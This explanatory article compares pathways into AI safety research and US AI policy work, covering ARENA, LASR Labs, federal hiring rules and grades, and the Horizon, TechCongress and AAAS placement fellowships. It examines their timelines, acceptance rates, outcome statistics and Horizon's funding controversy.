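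Most of the work is coding in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Participants rated their own skills out of ten at the start and end of the course. On average, their self-ratings rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations.

They also estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. ARENA publishes its exercises online, so a disciplined person who isn't admitted can study at home and lose less than six weeks, a small delay in a career change that usually takes a year or more. The course probably matters more to people who would never have finished alone. One participant said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

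### ARENA 8.0: 571 applications and 26 finishers

ARENA closed applications on March 8 and announced its decisions on April 15, after a coding test and interviews. Applicants waited just over five weeks for an answer and eleven weeks to begin. Both waits are much longer at MATS.

ARENA gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure fits better, because ARENA adds that eight of the 35 couldn't come, which leaves the 27 who started. The acceptance rate was therefore about 6%, or 5% if the lower figure is right. Either way, ARENA was about as selective as MATS. One person left partway through, and the other 26 described their job situation on the last day:

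| Situation on the last day | Participants |
|---|---|
| Had a confirmed full-time job in AI safety, starting within four months | 6 |
| In one or more hiring processes | 6 |
| Applying for jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 5 |
| Heading for an adjacent field (AI safety and biosecurity) | 1 |

The six people who had jobs at the end of the five weeks, almost a quarter of the group, all had their offers before the course began, so the course can't have caused those offers. It may well have made them better at their new jobs. ARENA described a similar group in its spring 2025 round, who came mainly because the material would help them in jobs they had already secured. That is a good reason to take the course, but it doesn't speed up anyone's entry into the field.

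By the last day, nobody had a confirmed full-time job that resulted from the course. Two of the six people in hiring processes said these had come about through being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", which is premature because neither had been placed yet.

A survey on the last day of ARENA would miss most of the course's effect on employment, even if that effect were large, because few employers advertise a post, interview candidates and make an offer within five weeks. ARENA surveys people at the start and end of each round and expects a fuller picture of this one to emerge over the following months, but its results include no later follow-up. A short survey of the 2025 participants, who have now had at least a year to look for work, would be much more informative than another last-day survey.

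### Earlier rounds of ARENA

The previous three rounds help explain where the job figures come from. ARENA ran its sixth round in September 2025 and its seventh in January 2026.

| | 5.0 (spring 2025) | 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 7.0 (winter 2026) | 8.0 (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 350 | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Held or were pursuing a doctorate | 11 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
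| Already in AI safety on arrival | 8 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Confirmed full-time safety job by the last day | 8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The two rounds with the most jobs at the end are also the two that began with eight people already in AI safety. This is what one would expect if the job figures mostly reflect who was admitted, but four rounds are too few to prove much. ARENA's definition of "already in AI safety" also varies slightly between rounds. In the latest round, for example, it includes people who had just finished a fellowship.

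The meaning of a "job" also varies between rounds. The eight offers in spring 2025 were mainly for research scientist and doctoral positions, so some were for university study. The four people counted in autumn 2025 had offers to start or continue full-time safety work, and anyone continuing had already entered the field.

The winter 2026 round comes closest to testing whether ARENA helps people change careers, because many of its participants were software engineers trying to leave ordinary industry jobs. Participants rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, the highest score ARENA had recorded, and staff thought the round was arguably the most successful of that grant period. On the last day, none of the 29 had a confirmed full-time safety job. Four were in hiring processes, one of them thanks to ARENA, and nearly everyone else was applying or planning to. ARENA noted that the job market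 remained highly competitive.

The last three rounds had 82 participants in total. By the last days of their rounds, at least five were in hiring processes that they attributed to ARENA or LISA, and one more had found a part-time role.

Participants seem to value the course for other reasons. When the summer 2026 group named the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned machine-learning skills, 12 mentioned personal connections and only four mentioned better career prospects. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. A five-week course is a quick way to find out whether the field is right, especially for somebody who would otherwise quit a job first. But many will then need a longer research program such as MATS.

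### LASR Labs: a team paper in thirteen weeks

LASR Labs is for people who already have roughly the skills that ARENA teaches. Participants spend the first week deciding which of the possible projects are worth doing. They then join teams of three or four, and each team has twelve weeks to write and submit a paper under an experienced supervisor. Recent supervisors have come from Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, all of which hire people like the participants.

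LASR Labs will pay each participant £15,000 for the round running from January 11 to April 9, 2027, up from £11,000 in summer 2026, and will cover food and flights. It helps foreign participants get visas, which Anthropic doesn't do for its fellows. The application deadline was September 20, and offers are due in November. Someone who applied at the deadline and started a job as soon as the program ended would take a little over six and a half months, about the same as the fastest path through the Anthropic Fellows Program.

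LASR Labs also has few places for its many applicants. Joe Hardie, co-director of the charity that runs it, told the interviewer Gaspar that one round had attracted about 500 applications. LASR Labs had 39 participants in 2025, according to Arcadia Impact's job advert *Operations Associate* (2026). If they were split evenly between two rounds, about 4% of applicants got a place.

Arcadia Impact reports that workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted seven of the eight papers from LASR Labs' summer 2024 and spring 2025 rounds. Workshop papers are easier to publish than main-conference papers, but LASR Labs also had three papers in the main conference in 2025. A published paper helps show that a newcomer can finish a piece of research. If it has several authors, an employer can't easily tell from the paper who did what, but the supervisor can.

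### What the 90% figure includes

LASR Labs says in its adverts for both summer 2026 and January 2027 that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It names employers including the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and OpenAI. It doesn't say how many alumni it heard from, how long after the program it checked, or what it counts as work.

It is also unclear whether the 90% includes PhD students. According to the next sentence in both adverts, many alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in their PhDs. The 90% probably includes these people. If it covered only alumni with ordinary jobs, the remaining 10% would have to contain all of these "many" alumni as well as everyone who had left the field.

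Older LASR Labs adverts also suggest that continued collaboration and doctoral study were common results of the program. In its 2025 advert, LASR Labs gave no percentage, but it listed four organizations where alumni had found work and said that "many more" were still working with their supervisors or doing safety research in PhD programs. In its 2024 advert, it reported that three people from the previous group were at the UK institute, one was at OpenAI, and several others were continuing to collaborate.

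PhDs and short grants can both be good outcomes, but neither is necessarily a full-time paid job. Suppose that out of 100 alumni, 60 have jobs, 20 are doing PhDs and ten are finishing projects with their supervisors on short grants. LASR Labs could truthfully say that 90% work in AI safety, but only 60% would have moved into paid jobs. The real split could be much better or worse than this.

Nobody outside ARENA and LASR Labs seems to have checked how many of their participants go on to work in AI safety. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, covers MATS and Pivotal but not ARENA or LASR Labs. It found that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards, which a program could also count as "work in AI safety".

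A high figure is still plausible, because LASR Labs accepts about one applicant in 25 and most of the people it accepts are ready to do research. Its claim about speed is also modest, since it says the program suits people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year.

### The years before the course

A program's quoted length doesn't include the time people spent gaining experience beforehand. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA in summer 2026, twelve held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight had earlier work or research experience in AI safety. By main occupation on arrival, eight were in safety work or fellowships, eight were doctoral students, and only one was a software engineer. Some had trained in epidemiology, neuroscience or particle physics.

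A doctorate usually takes at least three or four years. For a physicist who finishes one, takes ARENA and then finds a research job, the five weeks in London are a small fraction of the total time. ARENA says it isn't a true entry-level program. It looks for people who already program well in Python and are already likely to go into AI safety. The second criterion also makes the course's counterfactual effect harder to judge.

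LASR Labs is similar. Hardie told Gaspar that most participants were fairly experienced and already understood AI safety, often from an introductory reading group. In a recruitment email, Nawab (2026) described the program as for people ready to stop learning about AI safety and start contributing.

How much these earlier years should count depends on the reader. An epidemiologist who has already done a doctorate for its own sake only needs to know how long the rest will take, while an 18-year-old choosing a degree may still have all of those years ahead.

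Neither program requires a doctorate. ARENA's autumn 2025 round included four undergraduates, and its youngest participant was 18. ARENA noticed that undergraduates did exceptionally well in selection compared with earlier rounds. LASR Labs has also taken undergraduates, along with engineers who had spent a decade at Google. A young person who codes well and has read seriously about AI safety can therefore get in without formal credentials. Getting in may be harder now, because ARENA had twice as many applications in summer 2026 as in autumn 2025 and chose its most academically senior group so far.

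## A US federal agency career: from application to a policy post

Most people who join a US federal agency apply for a specific vacancy, whereas newcomers to alignment research usually apply to a program with one deadline and dozens of places. The agency fills the vacancy through steps set by law and by the rules of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office. These rules cover the competitive service, which had about 1.2 million employees in September 2024 and makes up most of the civilian workforce.

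### From the announcement to the first day

Suppose someone with a new master's degree in public policy wants a junior AI policy job at the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on AI chips. Before she hears about the job, a manager asks to fill it. Since October 2025, a hiring committee at each agency has had to approve every vacancy. Personnel staff then confirm which tasks and skills the job involves and post an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's job site.

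For almost any job a graduate would want, an applicant submits a résumé and may also face four essay questions. The Trump administration added these questions to job announcements in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). In one, applicants explain how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, giving one or two examples. Someone who wants to work on AI because they disagree with current policy may find that question hard to answer honestly.

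Once the announcement closes, personnel staff check whether each applicant may legally hold the post, which usually requires US citizenship. They then review education and experience. Agencies generally can't require a degree except for scientific, technical or professional posts that need one.

The next step is assessment. Applicants used to rate their own skills, often on a five-point scale. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, found that 90% of competitive announcements open to the public relied only on those ratings and a résumé review. This gave an advantage to applicants who called themselves experts at everything. Since May 2025, agencies can no longer rank applicants by self-assessment and must include at least one test of job skills, such as a work sample or structured interview. The change should help capable newcomers who are modest about their abilities.

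The agency then ranks the applicants and sends the manager a list of the best. Under the "rule of many", which took effect in November 2025, the agency can set a passing score or take a fixed number or percentage of top applicants, as FedManager's *Federal Hiring* explains. Military veterans get preference. The manager interviews some of the people on the list and usually selects someone, but in fiscal 2024, 12% of hiring managers reported selecting nobody. Agencies can share their lists, so a strong candidate who isn't selected at Commerce might get an offer from another agency without starting again.

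If the manager picks her, she receives a tentative offer. The agency then runs a background check, makes the offer official and agrees on a start date with her.

### What the 101 days leave out

Hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal 2024. The Federation of American Scientists splits this into 55 days from the manager's request to when the candidate accepts an offer, and 46 days from then to the first day of work.

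OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) set a hiring target of 80 days for both years, from a baseline of 101. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, but OPM doesn't seem to have published a newer government-wide average, so people outside government can't easily tell whether the recent changes have made hiring faster. Proper tests may well take longer to run than questionnaires.

The average is also a poor guide to how long a job search takes. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* come from 24 large agencies and measure the calendar days per hire, from when a manager's need for staff is confirmed to the new employee's first day. This includes time before the job is announced, when applicants can't yet apply, but the bigger problem is that it leaves out the time they spend on unsuccessful applications.

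For example, suppose the graduate sends her first application on January 1 and another at the start of each month. The first five fail. The sixth, sent on June 1, leads to a job that starts 80 days later, on August 20. The government might record 101 days for that hire, while her time to entry is about seven and a half months. If she had not succeeded until her twelfth application, the government's figure could be the same, but she would have waited well over a year. OPM's average also excludes applicants who never get a federal job, and there is no acceptance rate for junior AI policy posts to compare with the 5.7% at MATS.

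Agencies' own figures for hiring time can be wrong. GAO's *Time to Hire* (2026) covers hiring at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The agency's inspector general found that filling key posts took about 103 days in fiscal 2024. GAO's internal calculations had left out about 30% of the people hired into those posts and used inaccurate dates for the start of the hiring process. Other agencies may keep better records, but errors like these at an audit agency are a reason to be cautious about their figures too.

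### Grades, degrees and the climb to GS-15

The General Schedule (GS), a scale of 15 grades, sets pay for most white-collar federal employees. A GS-14 employee in the middle of the grade's pay range in Washington earned $163,104 in 2026. Team leaders and senior specialists in policy offices tend to be at GS-14 or GS-15, and executives and political appointees rank above them.

Education largely determines where a person without relevant experience can start. Under OPM's usual standards for administrative and policy jobs, the starting grades are:

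| Highest qualification | Starting grade | Promotions needed to reach GS-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | GS-5 | 7 |
| Bachelor's degree with high grades, or a year of graduate study | GS-7 | 6 |
| Master's or law degree | GS-9 | 5 |
| Doctorate | GS-11 | 4 |

These jobs normally skip GS-6, GS-8 and GS-10, so there are fewer promotions than grades. Our graduate would start at GS-9 and be promoted to GS-11, GS-12, GS-13, GS-14 and then GS-15. A doctorate would let her skip only one of those promotions, so it makes little sense to get a doctorate just to advance faster.

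Relevant experience can take the place of a degree, and from GS-12 upward, generally only experience qualifies an applicant. It doesn't have to come from government, or even from paid work. An engineer who has spent years on AI evaluations could apply directly for a GS-13 post open to the public, if the agency accepts that a year of that work was as demanding as a GS-12 job.

Until recently, a "time-in-grade" rule also required current federal employees at GS-5 and above to spend 52 weeks at one grade before a promotion to the next. My Federal Retirement lists the standard steps, including GS-9 to GS-11 after one year and GS-11 to GS-12 after another. At that pace, the five promotions from GS-9 to GS-15 take five years. If the graduate started in January 2027, she could reach GS-15 in January 2032 at the earliest, but she would probably take much longer. Many jobs have a ceiling well below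 GS-15, and people who reach it have to compete for a higher-grade vacancy.

The rule dated from 1950, when Congress wanted to prevent a permanent expansion of the civil service during the Korean War. The law behind it expired in 1978, but the restriction remained in regulation. OPM proposed abolishing it in the 1990s and again in 2008, when it issued a final rule but later withdrew it. OPM proposed abolishing it once more in May, in *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026), arguing that the rule kept managers from promoting qualified people. OPM published the final rule on October 19, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

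The change will hardly affect the graduate's five-year minimum, because OPM is keeping a separate requirement. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, had argued in *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (Basch, 2026) that an agency should be able to promote somebody who does a fantastic job for six months. To qualify for the next grade, however, employees generally still need a year of experience at the level just below it, or enough education where the standards allow that instead. If all her relevant experience comes from her GS-9 job, the graduate will still need a year of it before she can move to GS-11.

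The change mainly helps people who accepted a grade below their experience, such as an engineer who took a GS-9 job to get hired. Even they could avoid the old rule by competing for another post through an open announcement. OPM doesn't expect many very fast promotions. It cites an earlier pay experiment at China Lake, a naval research site, where staff without the restriction at first advanced more slowly than employees on the General Schedule.

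Reaching GS-15 is also a demanding definition of success, because the State Department's AI policy post required only a year of experience equivalent to GS-12. The graduate could have that after three years, including two promotions and a year at GS-12.

### Citizenship and security clearances

The citizenship requirement rules out many people who could join MATS or LASR Labs. Most foreign nationals can't enter AI policy through a federal agency until they naturalize, which takes years. 80,000 Hours notes that some congressional offices can hire green card holders, but that these jobs are even harder for them to get.

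Some posts also require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. Clearances are common in defense, intelligence and diplomacy, and less so in civilian offices that write technical standards. Investigators look into an applicant's past, and current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana even in states where it is legal, will generally disqualify them.

In the second quarter of fiscal 2024, the government took an average of 87 days to process an initial secret clearance and 174 days for top secret. Those averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases, and the times may have changed since. If the graduate's agency took the usual 55 days to reach an accepted offer and then waited 174 days for a top secret clearance, the process would take about 229 days, more than twice the government-wide average. Agencies can sometimes let people start on an interim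 clearance. Someone without one may have to turn down other jobs or live on savings while waiting.

### The freeze, the dismissals and the new recruiting drive

In 2025, hiring restrictions were a much bigger obstacle for applicants than slow paperwork. On January 20, President Trump froze civilian hiring, with exceptions for areas such as immigration enforcement, national security and public safety. He extended the freeze twice, until October 15, and in February ordered a plan under which agencies would hire no more than one person for every four who left. About 317,000 people left the federal workforce that year and about 68,000 joined, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. GAO counted about 66,000 hires in the first half of the year alone, so the two totals probably cover different groups of workers,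 but both counts show far more people leaving than joining.

Recent hires were especially vulnerable to dismissal. New employees usually serve a probationary period of at least a year, during which they have few rights to appeal a dismissal. In February 2025 agencies dismissed more than 24,000 probationary employees. Two federal judges ordered many of them reinstated in March, but higher courts put those orders on hold in April. Some people who had waited months for a federal job lost it within weeks of starting, for reasons unrelated to their work. OPM has since rewritten the appeals process for people dismissed during probation, and the new rule took effect on September 2 (OPM 2026).

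The graduate in the example also lost her most obvious route into an agency when President Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows program in February 2025. For decades, the program had placed people with new advanced degrees in two-year agency posts that could become permanent.

By spring 2026 the cuts were largely over, as the Miami Herald reported, and Kupor was promoting federal jobs again. A new program, Tech Force, offers younger workers two-year assignments. FedManager's *Federal Hiring Push, Contractor Cuts, Faster Retirements* reports that when Democrats in Congress asked what such short posts implied about the stability of federal careers, Kupor replied that young people don't think in terms of 40-year careers. Tech Force is mainly for people who can build software and work with data, so it suits an engineer better than a policy graduate. An OPM rule, *Hiring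 Authority for College Graduates*, took effect in March and gives agencies more flexibility to hire graduates at certain grades.

In August, OPM set a goal that at least 33% of people hired from outside government be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Its online hiring fair in October was less useful to newcomers because OPM limited it to people already in the hiring process. In November, Kupor and the transportation secretary went to Texas Christian University to persuade students to consider federal work. Newhouse (2026) found in *OPM’s federal hiring push runs up against young workers’ waning interest* that the government now has trouble attracting the people it wants.

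This is probably a better time for newcomers to apply than any point in 2025, and less competition from other young applicants would help too. But a federal job no longer offers the security that used to make up for slow promotion. Under a rule in force since March 2026, agencies can move career staff whose work involves making or advocating policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. These employees lose the right to appeal against dismissal, according to COSSA's *OPM Final Rule Expands Excepted Service, Raises Workforce Concerns*. OPM says it needs the change to deal with poor performance and misconduct, while critics fear it will politicize the civil service. An AI policy job could easily fall into the new category.

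### Whether to start at the bottom

Promotion to GS-15 is slow, which supports the warning from 80,000 Hours against starting in a low-level civil service job. Someone who expects governments to make their most important decisions about AI in the next few years would gain little from a rank they might reach in 2032.

The advice has an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant skills, credentials and contacts from outside government, and for civil servants who are already fairly senior. These people have far fewer promotions ahead of them. An engineer who enters at GS-13 needs two promotions to reach GS-15, while a new graduate who enters at GS-5 needs seven. 80,000 Hours suggests that others start with work at an AI company, a relevant degree, a junior think tank job or a placement such as the Horizon Fellowship, and it rates fellowships among the best ways into policy. Technical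 people can also apply to government institutes that recruit researchers directly.

The same guide gives the best argument for taking a junior job, which is that decision makers rely on experts, so people in "relatively junior roles can make a big difference". Putting a policy into practice is often harder than thinking of it, and much of that work falls to the people who draft definitions and answer other agencies' objections. Opportunities to change policy can also open and close quickly, so it helps to be working in government already when one appears.

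These two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because the warning is about taking a junior post in order to become senior, while the argument in favor is about what someone can do in the junior post. What they can do depends heavily on the office. In a small team writing export rules for AI chips, a GS-9 analyst may be one of the few people who understand how the chips work. In a large department, the same analyst might spend two years on routine correspondence under managers who aren't especially interested in AI risk. Neither 80,000 Hours nor OPM gives figures for how often each happens. Anna Nickelson's work on two bills took place in the Senate, where staff are much closer to decisions than they are in an agency.

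Before accepting an offer, applicants can ask who reads the team's memos, which rules it is drafting, and what the last person in the job worked on. If a junior post turns out badly, they can leave early. In fiscal 2023, 33,802 federal employees quit with less than a year of service. Someone who leaves after a year or two still has contacts and a working knowledge of how an agency operates, which 80,000 Hours considers hard to get any other way.

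## The Horizon Fellowship: a paid placement in US policy work

A newcomer can get into a US government office without competing for a vacancy there, through a placement fellowship. Several nonprofits run these fellowships, which pay a person to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed term. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started in 2022, runs the Horizon Fellowship for people who know about AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The institute's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was a real loss to government when technical people couldn't break into policy, and that there had been very few programs to send them to.

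### About ten months from application to first day

Applications for the 2026 round closed on August 28, 2025, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Fellows trained part-time and remotely from January to March 2026, looked for a host in April and May, and began full-time placements around summer. Someone who applied at the deadline and got an offer at the end of November would have waited about three months to hear back, and would have started work about ten months after applying if the placement began on July 1.

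The wait is easier than it sounds because fellows can keep their old jobs for most of it. The training takes about ten weeks and fits around full-time work. It covers how the federal government operates, memo writing, and policy analysis, and ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet people already in the field. By the time fellows give up a permanent job for a temporary one, they know where they will be working.

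In the 2026 round, Horizon paid fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows the equivalent of $75,000, plus $15,000 for health care. According to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon has raised these salaries to $130,000 and $78,000 for the 2027 round and added a senior level that pays at least $190,000. Fellows stay for 12 months and junior fellows for six, and either may get a second term.

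Fellows work at federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, and think tanks. Past hosts have included the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, which applicants can show through a job, research, coursework or serious self-study. It doesn't ask for policy experience.

However, Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks. The new master's graduate in the previous section would be a junior fellow, because she has less than three years of full-time work and no PhD, so Horizon couldn't place her in the Commerce Department. An engineer with four years of relevant experience could go straight there.

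A placement is full-time paid work, but like the MATS extension, it ends on a fixed date. If only an ordinary job counts as entering the field, a fellow who applied in August 2025 would enter it about 22 months after applying, or about 34 months with a second year-long term. A junior fellow would take about 16 months.

### What the host doesn't have to do

An agency can host a fellow without going through the ordinary federal hiring process. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* explains that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government. In the 2027 round, Horizon will spend about $150,000 a year on each mid-level fellow's salary and stipends, and the host will pay none of it.

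Horizon also does much of the vetting. Applicants answer written questions, go through interviews and reference checks, and take a short paid work test. A Senate office cannot easily tell from an unknown engineer's résumé whether the engineer can write a usable memo, but Horizon has already checked this by the time one of its fellows contacts the office.

Fellows still have to win their own placement. They decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Most fellows receive more than one offer.

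Some fellows still have to wait for a security clearance, and the delays can change the size of a class. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026), from a much older placement program, says that its number of fellows fluctuates in the first few months partly for this reason.

Staying on can be difficult too. A host observes a fellow's work for a year, much as Anthropic observes its fellows' work for four months. But Anthropic can offer a job to anyone it wants to keep, while an agency may have no vacancy, and a fellow who wants a career post there usually has to go through the ordinary hiring process.

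### What "over 90%" of alumni covers

Nearly everyone Horizon selects finds a host. Horizon reported a placement rate of 100% in its call for the 2026 round, which the opportunities site Rise reposted. A year later it reported "nearly 100%", so presumably at least one person has failed to find a host.

The figures for what fellows do afterward have also changed. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an early evaluation for donors, counted more than 50 fellows placed and found that everyone who had finished the fellowship was still in policy or public service. In 2025 Horizon still reported 100%, but that included alumni who had gone to graduate school. By July 2026 the figure was "over 90%", for alumni who had moved into full-time roles in policy and government.

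The apparent decline may come from a change in definition. If 65 of 70 alumni have policy jobs and five are in graduate school, the rate is 100% by the earlier definition, which counts graduate students, and 93% by the later one.

Horizon doesn't say how many alumni the newer 90% figure covers, but the number must be small, probably between 50 and 80. Horizon counted more than 85 fellows and alumni in summer 2025 and more than 100 a year later, and both totals include people still in their placements. The 2025 cohort, the largest until then, had 27 members, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

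Horizon's figure doesn't show how many of them have permanent government jobs, because "policy and government" can include think tanks. Some placements have led to government jobs or offers, though the individual cases don't show how often this happens. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, Politico reported. Two other fellows, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, got offers to continue in government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

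Figures from TechCongress, the program that placed Anna Nickelson in the Senate, show how much the wording matters. TechCongress says in one statement that over two thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. In its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, it reports that about a third stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. The two statements agree only if "public sector" includes nonprofits. TechCongress could even claim that nearly all its alumni work in policy, although only about a third work for the government. Horizon's share in government may be higher than that, but the "over 90%" figure doesn't establish it.

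Horizon's calls for applications give no acceptance rate or number of applicants. To match the acceptance rate of MATS's summer 2026 cohort, Horizon would have needed about 470 applicants for its 27 places in 2025.

### Two older programs

TechCongress, which has placed fellows since 2015, starts paying them sooner than Horizon does, but it asks them to take more of a chance:

| | Horizon, 2027 round | TechCongress, 2027 round |
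|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | August 30, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Pay begins | Around summer 2027 | Early January 2027 |
| When fellows find a host | Before they leave their old job | After they move to Washington |
| Pay | $130,000 a year with 3+ years' experience | $78,000 a year with 2–6 years' experience |
| Hosts | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | Congress |

Someone who applies to TechCongress at the deadline waits just over six months to start paid work, about four months less than a typical Horizon fellow. The first three weeks are orientation, with workshops on how Congress makes laws and how to write memos and oversight letters. Fellows then interview with congressional offices, which the 2026 cohort did in February and March. TechCongress reports that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement. However, 16 fellows arrived in January 2026 and it later counted 15 in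 that cohort, so one may have dropped out.

Horizon's early-career placements end in October, about 16 months after the application deadline. By December 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (27%) had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One of the latest five to do so advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls. For somebody who wants to work in Congress, the 27% figure is more useful than any of Horizon's because it has a clear denominator and counts one kind of job.

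Horizon's basic requirement is that fellows be eligible to work in the United States and able to start by August 2027, according to Rutgers University. TechCongress has a stricter rule, accepting only US citizens and some immigrants who came to the country as children.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its Science & Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) since 1973 and has more than 4,000 alumni. The program has the strictest credential requirements of the three, accepting scientists with doctorates and engineers with a master's degree and a lot of experience. Applications for 2026–27 opened on September 1, 2025, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Fellows in Congress usually serve from September to August, according to APS, a physics society that sponsors some of them. An early applicant therefore waits about a year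 to start.

AAAS selected 148 fellows for 2025–26, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. Only six of those in Congress belonged to a special AI group. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows for the previous year. The two counts may not cover exactly the same groups of fellows, but the federal hiring freeze and job cuts of 2025 probably contributed to a fall of that size. A placement fellow doesn't need a vacancy, but still needs an office that is willing and able to take someone on. AAAS reports only that "many" fellows remain in policy afterward.

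All three programs recruit once a year, so anyone who misses a deadline has to wait for the next round. TechCongress will next take applications in summer 2027, for a January 2028 start. If Horizon keeps to its usual calendar, someone who decides to apply in December 2026 can't begin a placement until around summer 2028. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is faster, but it is for people who already have government or policy experience.

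None of these programs has shown how many of its alumni would have gone into government anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed only "several" Horizon fellows, all of whom felt that the program had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, has found little rigorous evidence on whether public-sector fellowships keep people in government. It is studying four other programs, including the Presidential Management Fellows program that President Trump ended, by following their applicants for up to 19 years.

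### Who pays the people who help write AI law

Hosts get fellows for free because someone else pays, and critics object to the source of the money. In October 2023, Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for several of the senators leading on AI legislation. One fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had effectively created Horizon and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

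Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called this a conflict of interest and argued that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The AI researcher Deborah Raji was more worried about the policies themselves. Open Philanthropy has long focused on the danger that AI could destroy humanity. Raji feared that its network would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and expected it to push for a licensing system that only a few big AI companies could satisfy.

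Zwetsloot replied that Horizon doesn't pursue particular policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff.

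Some evidence supports Horizon's reply. Fellows choose which hosts to approach, and the Washington Examiner counted nine who had gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview.

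A program can also end up with like-minded fellows without screening anyone, if the people who hear about it already think alike. Horizon's call for its last round, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, appeared on a website for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extreme risks from AI. But university careers offices, such as Binghamton's and Rutgers's, also advertise the fellowship.

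Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the Politico investigation for *Fortune*, described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert. That is too strong a word for the fellows' placements, since Politico found many of them listed by name on Horizon's website. It is fairer about the money, since Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organizations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

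The Examiner's own concern, in late 2025, was almost the opposite of Raji's. It was that fellows had worked on export controls, which limit what chip companies can sell and which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office didn't respond when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that hosts alone decide what fellows work on.

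Neither article identifies a fellow who got a bill changed against the host's wishes. But fellows can still influence decisions, since busy lawmakers defer to staff who know the subject. Horizon's answer that the host makes the decisions does little to address this influence.

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also fund fellows in Congress. The comparison is fair on private funding. Stretton's rule, applied strictly, would probably stop a physics society from paying for a fellow who works on science budgets. But TechCongress takes no money from companies and caps each funder's share at 20% of its budget, and its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. Horizon says it has many donors. It would answer its critics better by adopting a similar cap than by repeating that it doesn't screen for ideology.

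Zwetsloot would prefer that Congress pay for its own experts, partly because offices need them to stand up to corporate lobbyists, and hopes that programs like Horizon will one day be unnecessary.

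## Government AI institutes that recruit researchers directly

The British government employs its own AI experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it launched as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Staff have since tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In May 2024 a committee of MPs praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it keep recruiting, according to Research Professional News. DSIT (2026) reported in its annual accounts that the institute had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, a net gain of about three a month since the launch.

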